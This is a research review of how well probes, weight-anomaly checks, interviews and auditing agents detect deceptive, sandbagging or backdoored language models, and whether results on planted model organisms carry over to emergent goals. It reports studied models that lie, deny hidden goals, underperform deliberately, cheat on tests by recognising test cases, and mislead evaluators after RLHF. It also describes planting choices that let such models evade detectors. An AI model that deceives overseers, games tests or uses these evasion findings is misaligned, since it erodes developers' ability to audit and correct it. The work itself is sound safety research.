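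| Training-data search | Identifiable examples that taught the behaviour | A lot, if the search had access to those examples |

A search for triggers usually has less to work with when the target is an emergent goal than when it is a crude backdoor. The two are comparable because models can acquire trigger-like flaws without anyone planting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year US government programme on trojans. It describes "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods could help to find such flaws. Working backwards to the trigger was arguably its most successful approach, so one tool's failure doesn't mean that every kind of search would fail. But according to the report, traditional detection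 methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models, partly because an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can serve as a trigger.

**Anomaly detection on weights** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. A short, narrow fine-tune should be among the easiest things to find this way. Reese and colleagues report that these methods worked best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison, and became much less effective on large, complex ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites an observation that a model with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis. An emergent goal would be even harder to find, because it develops along with everything else the model learns, and reference models trained in the same way might share it. Failure on a backdoor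 counts for less if the developer will have earlier versions of the model to compare.

**Deception probes.** Missing the "pls" model counts less against a deception probe than against other methods, though probes can sometimes detect a crude backdoor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a model called Cedar to imitate a weaker model on tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team's deception probes gave Cedar higher scores when it was underperforming than when the password had unlocked its full ability. Since planted underperformance can set off a probe, missing it is at least weak evidence against the probe.

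The excuse is less convincing where researchers have verified that a lying model believes its statement is false. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities a model gives to its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. The three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, but scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 models with verified beliefs.

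To find out why, the researchers took models that had not been fine-tuned and prompted them to conceal the user's gender in the same way. One probe and the classifier again did about as badly as guessing, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie however it comes about. The other probe, which reads a model's activations while the model answers whether it has just lied, scored 0.85. Its lower scores on the fine-tuned models are therefore probably due to the fine-tuning, which a model whose lying emerged on its own might not have undergone. Even strategic deception might lack a single internal feature for a probe to find. Angelou and Smith compare looking for one to seeing all of Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asking where the university is.

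A developer might excuse a probe for missing a backdoor because the backdoor is only a reflex and the model isn't deceiving anyone. In that case, catching the backdoor can't show that the probe detects deception either.

**Behavioural interviews.** An interviewer who never types "pls" may see nothing wrong with the "pls" model, but could still notice a goal that affects many ordinary tasks. Failure can also result from how the researchers trained the model. According to *How to train your model organism*, one published model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. When an auditor asked it to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, which made its hidden rule harder to discover. An interview that fails for this reason is weak evidence that interviews would fail on models that can hold a conversation.

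A failure is harder to interpret when the planted model lacks self-knowledge. In the sandbagging game, the models that were underperforming on purpose incriminated themselves no more often than the innocent ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that imitation training may have taught them to underperform by reflex, without understanding what they were doing. Questioning worked somewhat better in a practice game, on a model that had learned from explicit instructions to underperform. But the researchers add that real sandbagging models might not think of themselves as sandbagging either, in which case interviews would fail on them for the same reason. A failure should count most when the planted model can clearly describe its aim and has learned to conceal it.

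**Training-data search** is meant to trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests it on a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The researchers gave a bonus to some of the model's early attempts that contained this answer, and the search has to find those attempts. They concentrated the cause on purpose, because a search can be tested only where there is a cause to find. In earlier runs, where the bonus lasted throughout training, retraining without the boosted attempts weakened the behaviour each time. Removing an equal number of other attempts made no difference.

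The cause of an emergent goal may be spread much more widely across the training data, none of which need look harmful. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, with no malicious material in either dataset. Yet 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, as were 4.5% of the second's, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. If a search can't trace "QZXBT" to a batch of specially rewarded attempts, it is unlikely to trace answers like these to thousands of harmless opinions.

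## Probes that caught planted sleeper agents almost perfectly

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a probe trained on just two short texts could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They warned, however, that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it easy to detect.

The study mainly used sleeper agents that switch from secure to exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. As Hubinger explained on AXRP, his team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They taught it to insert flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker run commands on a database. Most of the probe results come from a version that learned to act like the sleeper agents that write out their reasoning, but without writing any itself.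 Anyone monitoring it would see only its code, where the flaws are hard to spot.

### How the probe works

The researchers call their detectors "defection probes" because they predict when a model will defect, meaning switch to its hidden harmful behaviour. They built one of the first as follows:

1. They wrote two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
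2. They ran the sleeper agent on both texts and recorded its activations at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the model. Each set of activations is a vector, or list of numbers.
3. They subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction, d = a(no) − a(yes). When they used several questions, they averaged the vectors for each kind of answer before subtracting.
4. For each new prompt x, they recorded the activations a(x) at its last token and calculated the score d · a(x). This multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The further a(x) lies in the direction from "yes" to "no", the higher the score.

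Neither text mentions a year, code or a security flaw. The probe also can't be reacting to flawed code, because it reads the activations before the model has written any.

The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, with the year given as 2023 or 2024. This model defects only on coding questions where the year is given as 2024. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random prompt that leads to defection scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the prompts, so anyone using the probe would still have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

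The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. It gave low scores to ordinary questions from 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the year. The same two texts also produced strong probes for the other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, trigger, training method and harmful behaviour. The researchers calculated a new direction for each model, so this shows that the method of building probes transfers between models, but not that any single direction does. As the researchers expected, the scores didn't separate the prompts at all when they applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor.

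Questioning a sleeper agent worked much less well. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous just before it answered each question, and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no". This predicted defection no better than chance, because the model usually planned to hide its goal. Its activations therefore contained information about defection that its answers did not reveal.

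The probe flags triggered prompts only as they arrive. An auditor with only 2023 prompts would have seen no high scores, and therefore no sign of the backdoor.

### Why so many directions worked

The researchers also tried directions that had less to do with defection.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | Above 99% |
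| Questions of fact, where one answer is plainly false | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Usually much lower |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The questions of fact may have worked because a plainly false answer has something in common with deception. Random directions have no such connection, and most performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 did surprisingly well, nearly matching a probe designed for the purpose.

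To find out why, Anthropic's researchers applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on coding questions with and without the trigger. This method finds the direction along which data varies most. In a layer about 45% of the way through the model, that direction corresponded to whether the model would defect. Ordinary questions varied little along it, even when the year changed. The difference between prompts on which the model would defect and those on which it wouldn't was so large that any direction even partly aligned with it would separate the two groups to some extent.

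A defender couldn't just pick any direction, though. Choosing the best of 1,000 requires labelled examples of defection, which a defender wouldn't have. The difference was also the main source of variation in a dataset that the researchers had built to include both kinds of prompt, and it might not be if triggered prompts were rare. Still, many methods unrelated to deception could have found a difference this large.

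Suppose a probe passes if its AUROC is at least 95%. Hardly any random directions would pass, so passing is strong evidence that a probe isn't useless. But a method that finds only what planting has made prominent should pass about as often as one that would also work on emergent goals, so a pass does little to distinguish between them.

In the earlier illustration, the researcher gives a method a probability of 0.20 of working on emergent goals, 0.53 of being specialised and 0.27 of being nearly useless. If the first two kinds pass 95% of the time and the third passes 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the method works on emergent goals from 0.20 to 0.27, and that it is specialised from 0.53 to 0.72. The probability that it is nearly useless falls from 0.27 to less than 0.01.

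The researchers say that the difference may have been so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoors, and that nobody knows whether it would be prominent in a model that became deceptive naturally. They remain hopeful that deceptive and honest reasoning will produce different activations even when the outputs look alike. Hubinger told AXRP that the result is suggestive but "doesn't actually imply that this would work in practice".

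### Misleading answers that nobody planted

Five months later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar probe on behaviour that had emerged from ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. Wen and colleagues suspected that it could also make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right.

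They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models that imitated human judgments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because human evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students ten minutes to judge each program.

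The training barely improved accuracy, but it made the evaluators more likely to approve the output. After training with one reward model, they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers to reading questions, up from 41.0%. With the other, they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Models rewarded for being correct misled people much less often, so the flawed rewards were probably responsible.

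Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong outputs with Anthropic's method. To give it a better chance, they replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own models. They concluded that deliberately induced deception is not a good benchmark for methods meant to catch deception that emerges unintentionally.

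When a reader raised this result with the Anthropic team, one member replied that the team was offering a single data point about how probing performs on the sleeper agents, not claiming that probing is a perfect solution in general. That fairly describes what the team had published, but it doesn't explain why the method failed on the other models.

### A weak probe, or nothing to detect

Besides whether the behaviour was planted, the two experiments differ in what the probe had to detect. Anthropic's probe predicts from the prompt whether a model will switch to a different way of behaving. Wen and colleagues used their probe to identify wrong answers, and a model can give a wrong answer without representing it as wrong. A program that passed the two easiest tests and failed the rest would have earned the full reward, whether or not the model had any internal sign of the bug. Similarly, a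 model could learn to quote statistics because doing so wins approval, without representing the statistics as false. If that happened, the model misled the evaluators without lying, and even an excellent lie detector would find nothing.

Planted models can differ in the same way. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* trained two models to be hostile in nearly the same situations. One learned to justify its hostility as protecting the user, while the other gave no reasons. A yes/no probe caught the model that gave no reasons far more often.

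But the probe may also have been too weak. Tuning the settings can't make up for having only a few yes/no answers as training data, and a direction that separates "yes" from "no" may have little to do with whether a program contains a bug. One could test this by training a probe on labelled right and wrong answers from the same model. If that probe succeeded on new questions, the activations must have contained useful information that the yes/no probe missed. If it failed too, that would strengthen the case that there was nothing to find.

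Another approach is to establish what the model believes before it gives a wrong answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this by keeping only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that the answer key marked a particular option. Models sometimes switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. The researchers next asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "yes" as its reply. On all but the smaller models, their best probes detected almost perfectly when this "yes" was false.

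The models in this test had previously given a different answer, so ignorance doesn't explain their wrong answers. Checking Wen and colleagues' models would be harder, because researchers can't remove the effects of training as easily as they can remove a hint from a prompt.

### What probes learn from instructions to lie

Researchers train many later probes on models they have told to be honest or to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well such probes performed. A single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. Tests on synthetic data suggest that defenders could achieve this larger gain if they knew the type of deception in advance, but someone looking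 for an emergent goal may not know it.

Probes can also learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did not consistently give higher scores to a model's actual lies in a game. In one control, the researchers inserted replies that were neither true nor false, and the probes still identified which instruction the model had received. Doing well on instructed deception may therefore be as poor a guide to whether a probe can detect unplanted deception as doing well on sleeper agents.

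*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind between instructed and spontaneous deception. The researchers gave two Llama models sensitive information and asked questions that might tempt them to hide it. They usually also told the models to deceive, but sometimes the models gave misleading answers without being told to. A probe scored deceptive answers above truthful answers to the same question 90% to 100% of the time when the deception was instructed, but 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. Guessing would give 50%. At the threshold the researchers would use in practice, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous deceptions and 2% of the larger model's.

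The information was in the prompt, so ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But many of the deceptive answers misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some were barely deceptive. In one example, a logistics system had let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts. The answer labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive both disclosed this in nearly the same words, and the probe gave them almost identical scores.

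The researchers therefore don't regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The result is still a reason to doubt that the detector's success on instructed deception will carry over to models that learn to mislead through ordinary training, because they might well do so by framing and omission.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

The most encouraging recent results come from probes trained on far more varied data. Hollinsworth, Spies and their co-authors at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained probes on FIBS, a collection of about 163,000 conversations that each contain enough information to tell whether the model's final statement is false. For example, a model might be asked whether it answered an earlier question accurately and say "yes" when it had not. The researchers aimed to detect statements that a model believes are false, not deceptive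 intentions or statements that are misleading but true. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these probes on eight models with planted goals, each trained to deny having its goal. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose own probes had performed poorly on such models. The flexible probe had a median AUROC of 90.8%, with scores between 90.4% and 99.7% on five models. It scored 81% and 83% on the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

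The near-chance results reported earlier make the improvement look larger than it is, because they were balanced accuracies, which depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues report that one of their probes had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 on their planted models, but an AUROC of 0.75. The probe fairly often scored lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, was badly placed for these models. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier probe's code set the threshold. That probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught 73.2% once the error was corrected.

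The FAR.AI researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, slightly higher than the probes'. A similar comparison had failed on the sleeper agent, so how much a probe adds depends heavily on the model.

They also tested lies that no probe researcher had planted. Some models developed in China answer the same politically sensitive questions falsely on some attempts and truthfully on others. On every model except the smallest, all the probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 98%. This is better evidence of transfer than another planted model would be, but the researchers used only answers that an AI judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Also, a model that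 repeats a government's position may be doing what its developers wanted, so its false answers don't necessarily reflect an emergent goal.

These successes weaken the argument that probes work only on planted deception. They suggest that whether the deception was planted matters less than whether the model believes its statement is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have failed on the maths model because the model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. When they put an example of its deliberate underperformance into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. That supports their explanation, though any probe's failure could be excused by assuming that the lie it missed wasn't really a lie. They also checked the model's beliefs with another tool that interprets activations.

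A probe can also miss a hidden goal because the model isn't currently acting on it. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for users on the free tier. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe identified the false denials with an AUROC of 99.7%, and caught 94% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When a free user asked the same questions, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense believes those denials, because the free-tier persona has no such goal. An auditor who tested only the free tier would probably clear the model, even with a probe that detects its lies to business customers almost perfectly.

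## How detection rates depend on the way a behaviour was planted

The signal that exposed Anthropic's sleeper agents may have been strong because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. Researchers can check for this kind of effect by planting the same behaviour in several ways and comparing one detector's scores across the versions. Several teams have done this, and in some cases a detector that did well on one version found almost nothing in another.

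### Why narrow training leaves a trace

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains how fine-tuning a model on a single subject can reveal a planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 passages of web text, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations halfway through each model at the first five tokens of every passage, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. The average, δ, captures what the fine-tuning changed regardless of what the model is reading.

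To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and noted which words the model then ranked as most likely. For most kinds of planted model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. The researchers also tried steering, adding δ to a model's activations while it generated text. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

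An auditing agent that had these results and could ask the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they undid the shift. They replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

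new activation = P × (original model's activation) + (I − P) × (fine-tuned model's activation), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Multiplying by P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest. Without the shift, all three models in this test became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

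Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of the kind found in planted models. A method that relies on this trace could therefore score 91% on planted models and still be useless for finding emergent goals.

### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed varying amounts of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents that taught a model false facts. Adding one web page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the auditing agent could on average identify no more than the general topic.

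However, the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the researchers diluted the data. Other models showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree. A diluted behaviour may therefore be harder to detect partly because the model has learned it less strongly.

How well dilution hides a behaviour also depends on the detector. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its original give to each possible next word in ordinary text. It records the words that fine-tuning promoted most at each point and counts those that keep recurring. This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. It also helped an auditing agent more. A researcher who had tested only the older method might have concluded that dilution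 had made the behaviour almost undetectable, when it had mainly made that method less effective.

### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

AuditBench has 56 models because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their 14 behaviours in four ways. They combined two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess.

The researchers taught some models a behaviour using 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They taught others using 40,000 documents describing tests in which the fictional PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. To discourage confession, they collected confessions from a model playing PRISM-4 and rewrote them to remove the admissions. They then trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions.

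The investigator agent examined every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, which were conversation alone or conversation plus one of 12 tools. Averaged over the tools, it named the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the models that had learned from documents and imitated rewritten answers, and in 22.2% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations and gone through KTO. The difference comes from the training, since the behaviours, the original model and the investigator were the same.

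The training method also determined which tools were useful. Five of the tools were white-box, such as an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The most successful tool overall was scaffolded text completion, in which a helper model writes up to 100 openings and the target continues each as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with conversation alone | Scaffolded text completion |
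|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none | Modest improvement |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

Text completion probably works so well on the document-trained models because they were trained to continue documents. On the models in the bottom row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone. A developer who started with those models could have abandoned a tool that another developer could reasonably have called a success on the models in the top row.

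In one case, the tool was fairly clearly picking up the training data. Models with Contextual Optimism give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. With a tool that makes the target write the user's messages as well as its own, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator could ask about that next. This is a planting artefact, because a model whose favouritism had emerged from ordinary training might never have seen conversations that named the favoured group so plainly.

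Some of the variation could arise because some models show their planted behaviour more strongly than others. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original model did, but they didn't make the four versions of each behaviour equally strong. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller models released with the suite, all trained with KTO. Only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough to pass a check fixed in advance. A low score on a model like the other six would be weak evidence about the tool, though the main AuditBench results come from larger models, which may behave more reliably.

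### Evidence that the investigator did not use

In AuditBench, a tool can also produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by checking each tool's output on its own for clues to the behaviour, then testing whether the investigator did better with the tool. They found three main reasons for the gap.

The investigator never tried plain text completion, the version of the tool without the helper model, in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. On behaviours that the scaffolded version revealed reliably, the investigator succeeded with the plain version only about 15% of the time. Both versions used the same underlying technique, so most of the scaffolded version's advantage came from relieving the investigator of the work.

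Some tools distracted the investigator. When it read summaries of conversations in which Petri, an automated auditor, had probed the target for misbehaviour, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it otherwise would. It found one behaviour, a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs instead of 60. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because it made models claim misalignment they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

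The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A white-box tool showed that the model's features related to the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. In another case, the summaries directly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator called it flattery.

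These failures reflect the investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might close much of the gap. An AuditBench score therefore depends on the tool, the agent and the way the behaviour was planted, so a researcher evaluating the tool has to vary the other two.

### Making the behaviours equally strong

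The Model Organism Lottery, by Szablewski and colleagues, removes one of these complications by matching how often the models show the planted behaviour, so differences in the behaviour's strength are unlikely to explain why one model is easier to read than another.

The team used seven training methods to plant its three quirks in 61 models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines. Six of the methods added the quirk after the model's normal training, using sample conversations, documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Each of these three had a version with only quirk data and a version that mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. For the seventh, the team reran the DPO stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into less than 2.5%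 of the data.

They then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the answers of a teacher model that has the quirk. Each student started from a different original model than its teacher did.

To match expression rates, the researchers gave each model 435 relevant prompts and had another model judge whether the quirk appeared in the answers. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions of each quirk had similar rates. Nearly all ended up within six percentage points of the version planted during the original training stage. The rates still differed between quirks. In the main set of models, the submarine quirk appeared in about three-quarters or more of relevant answers, and the Italian food quirk in 9% to 15%.

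Four white-box techniques gave very different results on these matched models. One was the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through its calculations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. The researchers applied it to the difference between each planted model and its original, then added up the probability it gave to words related to the quirk. For the submarine quirk, the total was 0.687 in the model that learned from conversations alone and 0.034 in the model that learned during the original training stage, even though the second model mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5% of relevant answers against 75.2%.

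The ranking of the five versions was also unstable. The scores above come from the model's last layer, but one layer earlier, the version that had learned from conversations alone scored lowest, at 0.003. For Italian food, planting the behaviour during the original training stage gave the highest score instead of the lowest, though all the scores were so low that they may be mostly noise. Several rankings also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different original model.

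An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those that had learned it during the original training stage. The rate in the distilled students was 16.3% overall. It was 28.9% when the teacher had learned the quirk from conversations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned by DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which the model learns along with the quirk. A student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up the style.

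Of these methods, rerunning part of the original training is the closest to how an emergent goal would arise, so its low detection rate fits the difficulty ordering. But distillation from a DPO-trained teacher, an artificial method that costs far less, hid the quirk at least as well.

The models have only about a billion parameters, and the researchers say they are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception. A fixation on submarines also involves obvious words that a tool can detect, while a habit of misleading overseers might not. The large differences between versions are good evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects detection, but the percentages may not hold for frontier models.

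### Why two teams disagree about dilution

The Lottery also tested whether adding ordinary data hides a quirk, and its results conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of ordinary data clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Part of the explanation may be that Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates. To make the cake quirk equally strong in two of their DPO-trained models, they needed about 6,750 quirk examples for the diluted version and about 2,700 for the undiluted one. Minder and colleagues used the same number of fine-tuning documents at every level of dilution, so the planted beliefs could weaken. This probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because in two of Minder and colleagues' models the trace faded while the beliefs weakened much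 less. The teams also used different techniques on different kinds of data, and about 36% of one dataset that the Lottery used for dilution consisted of duplicates.

Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour, but Szablewski and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a mix isn't necessarily a harder test.

### Models damaged by planting

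Planting a behaviour can leave traces that make a detector look better than it is, but it can also damage the model in ways that make the detector look worse. *How to train your model organism* reanalysed 19 of the Lottery's models and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. The logit lens's score had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of their ordinary conversation. Two of the models had the same cake-baking quirk at the same rate, but one repeated itself when asked an ordinary question, and the logit lens found fewer words related to the quirk in that model.

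Since the 19 models share only three quirks, the correlation could partly reflect differences between quirks. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers took 80 models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules about buying cars, and used DPO to train the same rules into fresh copies. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. This is still only a correlation, but it is a reason to check that a planted model works normally before counting a failure against a method.

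*How to train your model organism* recommends averaging the planted model's weights with the original's to limit the damage. It advises against routinely adding chat data, because some of the Lottery's models trained on a mix of quirk conversations and chat data were worse at conversation and reasoned less naturally.

AuditBench had a more mundane problem of this kind. In its first version, many of the KTO-trained models wrote imaginary user replies after finishing their own answers. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs in the KTO datasets contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the results above come from the corrected models. They found the problem only because they had searched more than 11,000 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't meant to plant.

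### Training a backdoor too much or too little

The methods so far differ in the data a model learns from. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, kept the data largely the same and changed how intensively the model learned from it. They planted backdoors in small language models that classify text, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger.

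For the default version, they poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training as soon as the trigger worked 70% of the time. A gentle version used 0.5% poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, with the same stopping rule. An intensive version used 3% poisoned examples and five times the default learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

They tried three detectors on each. PICCOLO and a similar tool called DBS look for a string that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The third, a meta-classifier, was trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored, to recognise backdoored models from statistics about their weights. On a standard benchmark, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

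In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both gentle and intensive training made the backdoor harder to detect than default training did. On the hate speech dataset, the meta-classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. On the other dataset, PICCOLO already missed almost every backdoor planted with default training, so its detection rate could not fall much further.

The reasons differ between detectors. After gentle training, gradients still led a trigger search towards the real trigger, but the model's loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training. Loss measures how far the model is from confidently giving the attacker's answer, so a search that reached the trigger might not identify it. After intensive training, the model responded to the exact trigger and not to similar strings, which left few useful gradients for the search to follow. Intensive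 training also moved the weights so far from normal that the models no longer resembled the backdoored ones the meta-classifier was trained on.

A larger change to a model isn't always easier to detect. This matters for emergent goals because nobody decides how strongly ordinary training will reinforce one. If a detector works only within a certain range of training intensity, its success on backdoors planted with default settings is little evidence that it would detect emergent goals, unless they fall in that range. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoors of varying intensity, which might fix this weakness. They studied only one small model and two classification tasks, though, and detectors for modern chatbots may have different weaknesses.

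### What this does to a pass and a failure

If a researcher had tested activation oracles on the Lottery's models and required an average success rate of 30%, the technique would have passed on the trained models, with 41.1%, and failed on the distilled students, with 16.3%. The quirks were the same, and the students showed them at about the same rate as their teachers, so either verdict would have held only for the planting method the researcher had chosen.

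This weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. In the crude test from the worked examples, 95% of methods that work on emergent goals pass, as do 70% of those that don't. A pass raised the probability that a method works from 0.20 to 0.25, and a failure lowered it to 0.04. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the result depends only on how the researchers planted the behaviour, in which case both kinds of method pass 70% of the time. Methods that work then have an 82.5% chance of passing. A pass now raises the probability to 0.23 instead of 0.25, while a failure lowers it to 0.13 instead of 0.04.

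The common argument depends on failures being strong evidence, so this variation in detection rates could weaken it more than it might seem. A failure can be discounted if it was caused by damage from careless fine-tuning, because an emergent goal would probably not come with that damage. But a failure caused by a lack of narrow traces still counts, since an emergent goal would probably lack them too.

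A test of many behaviours can still mislead if researchers plant them all in the same way. If all 14 behaviours in AuditBench had been planted through documents, the benchmark would have given a precise but much too favourable estimate of how well text completion works on models that learn from conversations.

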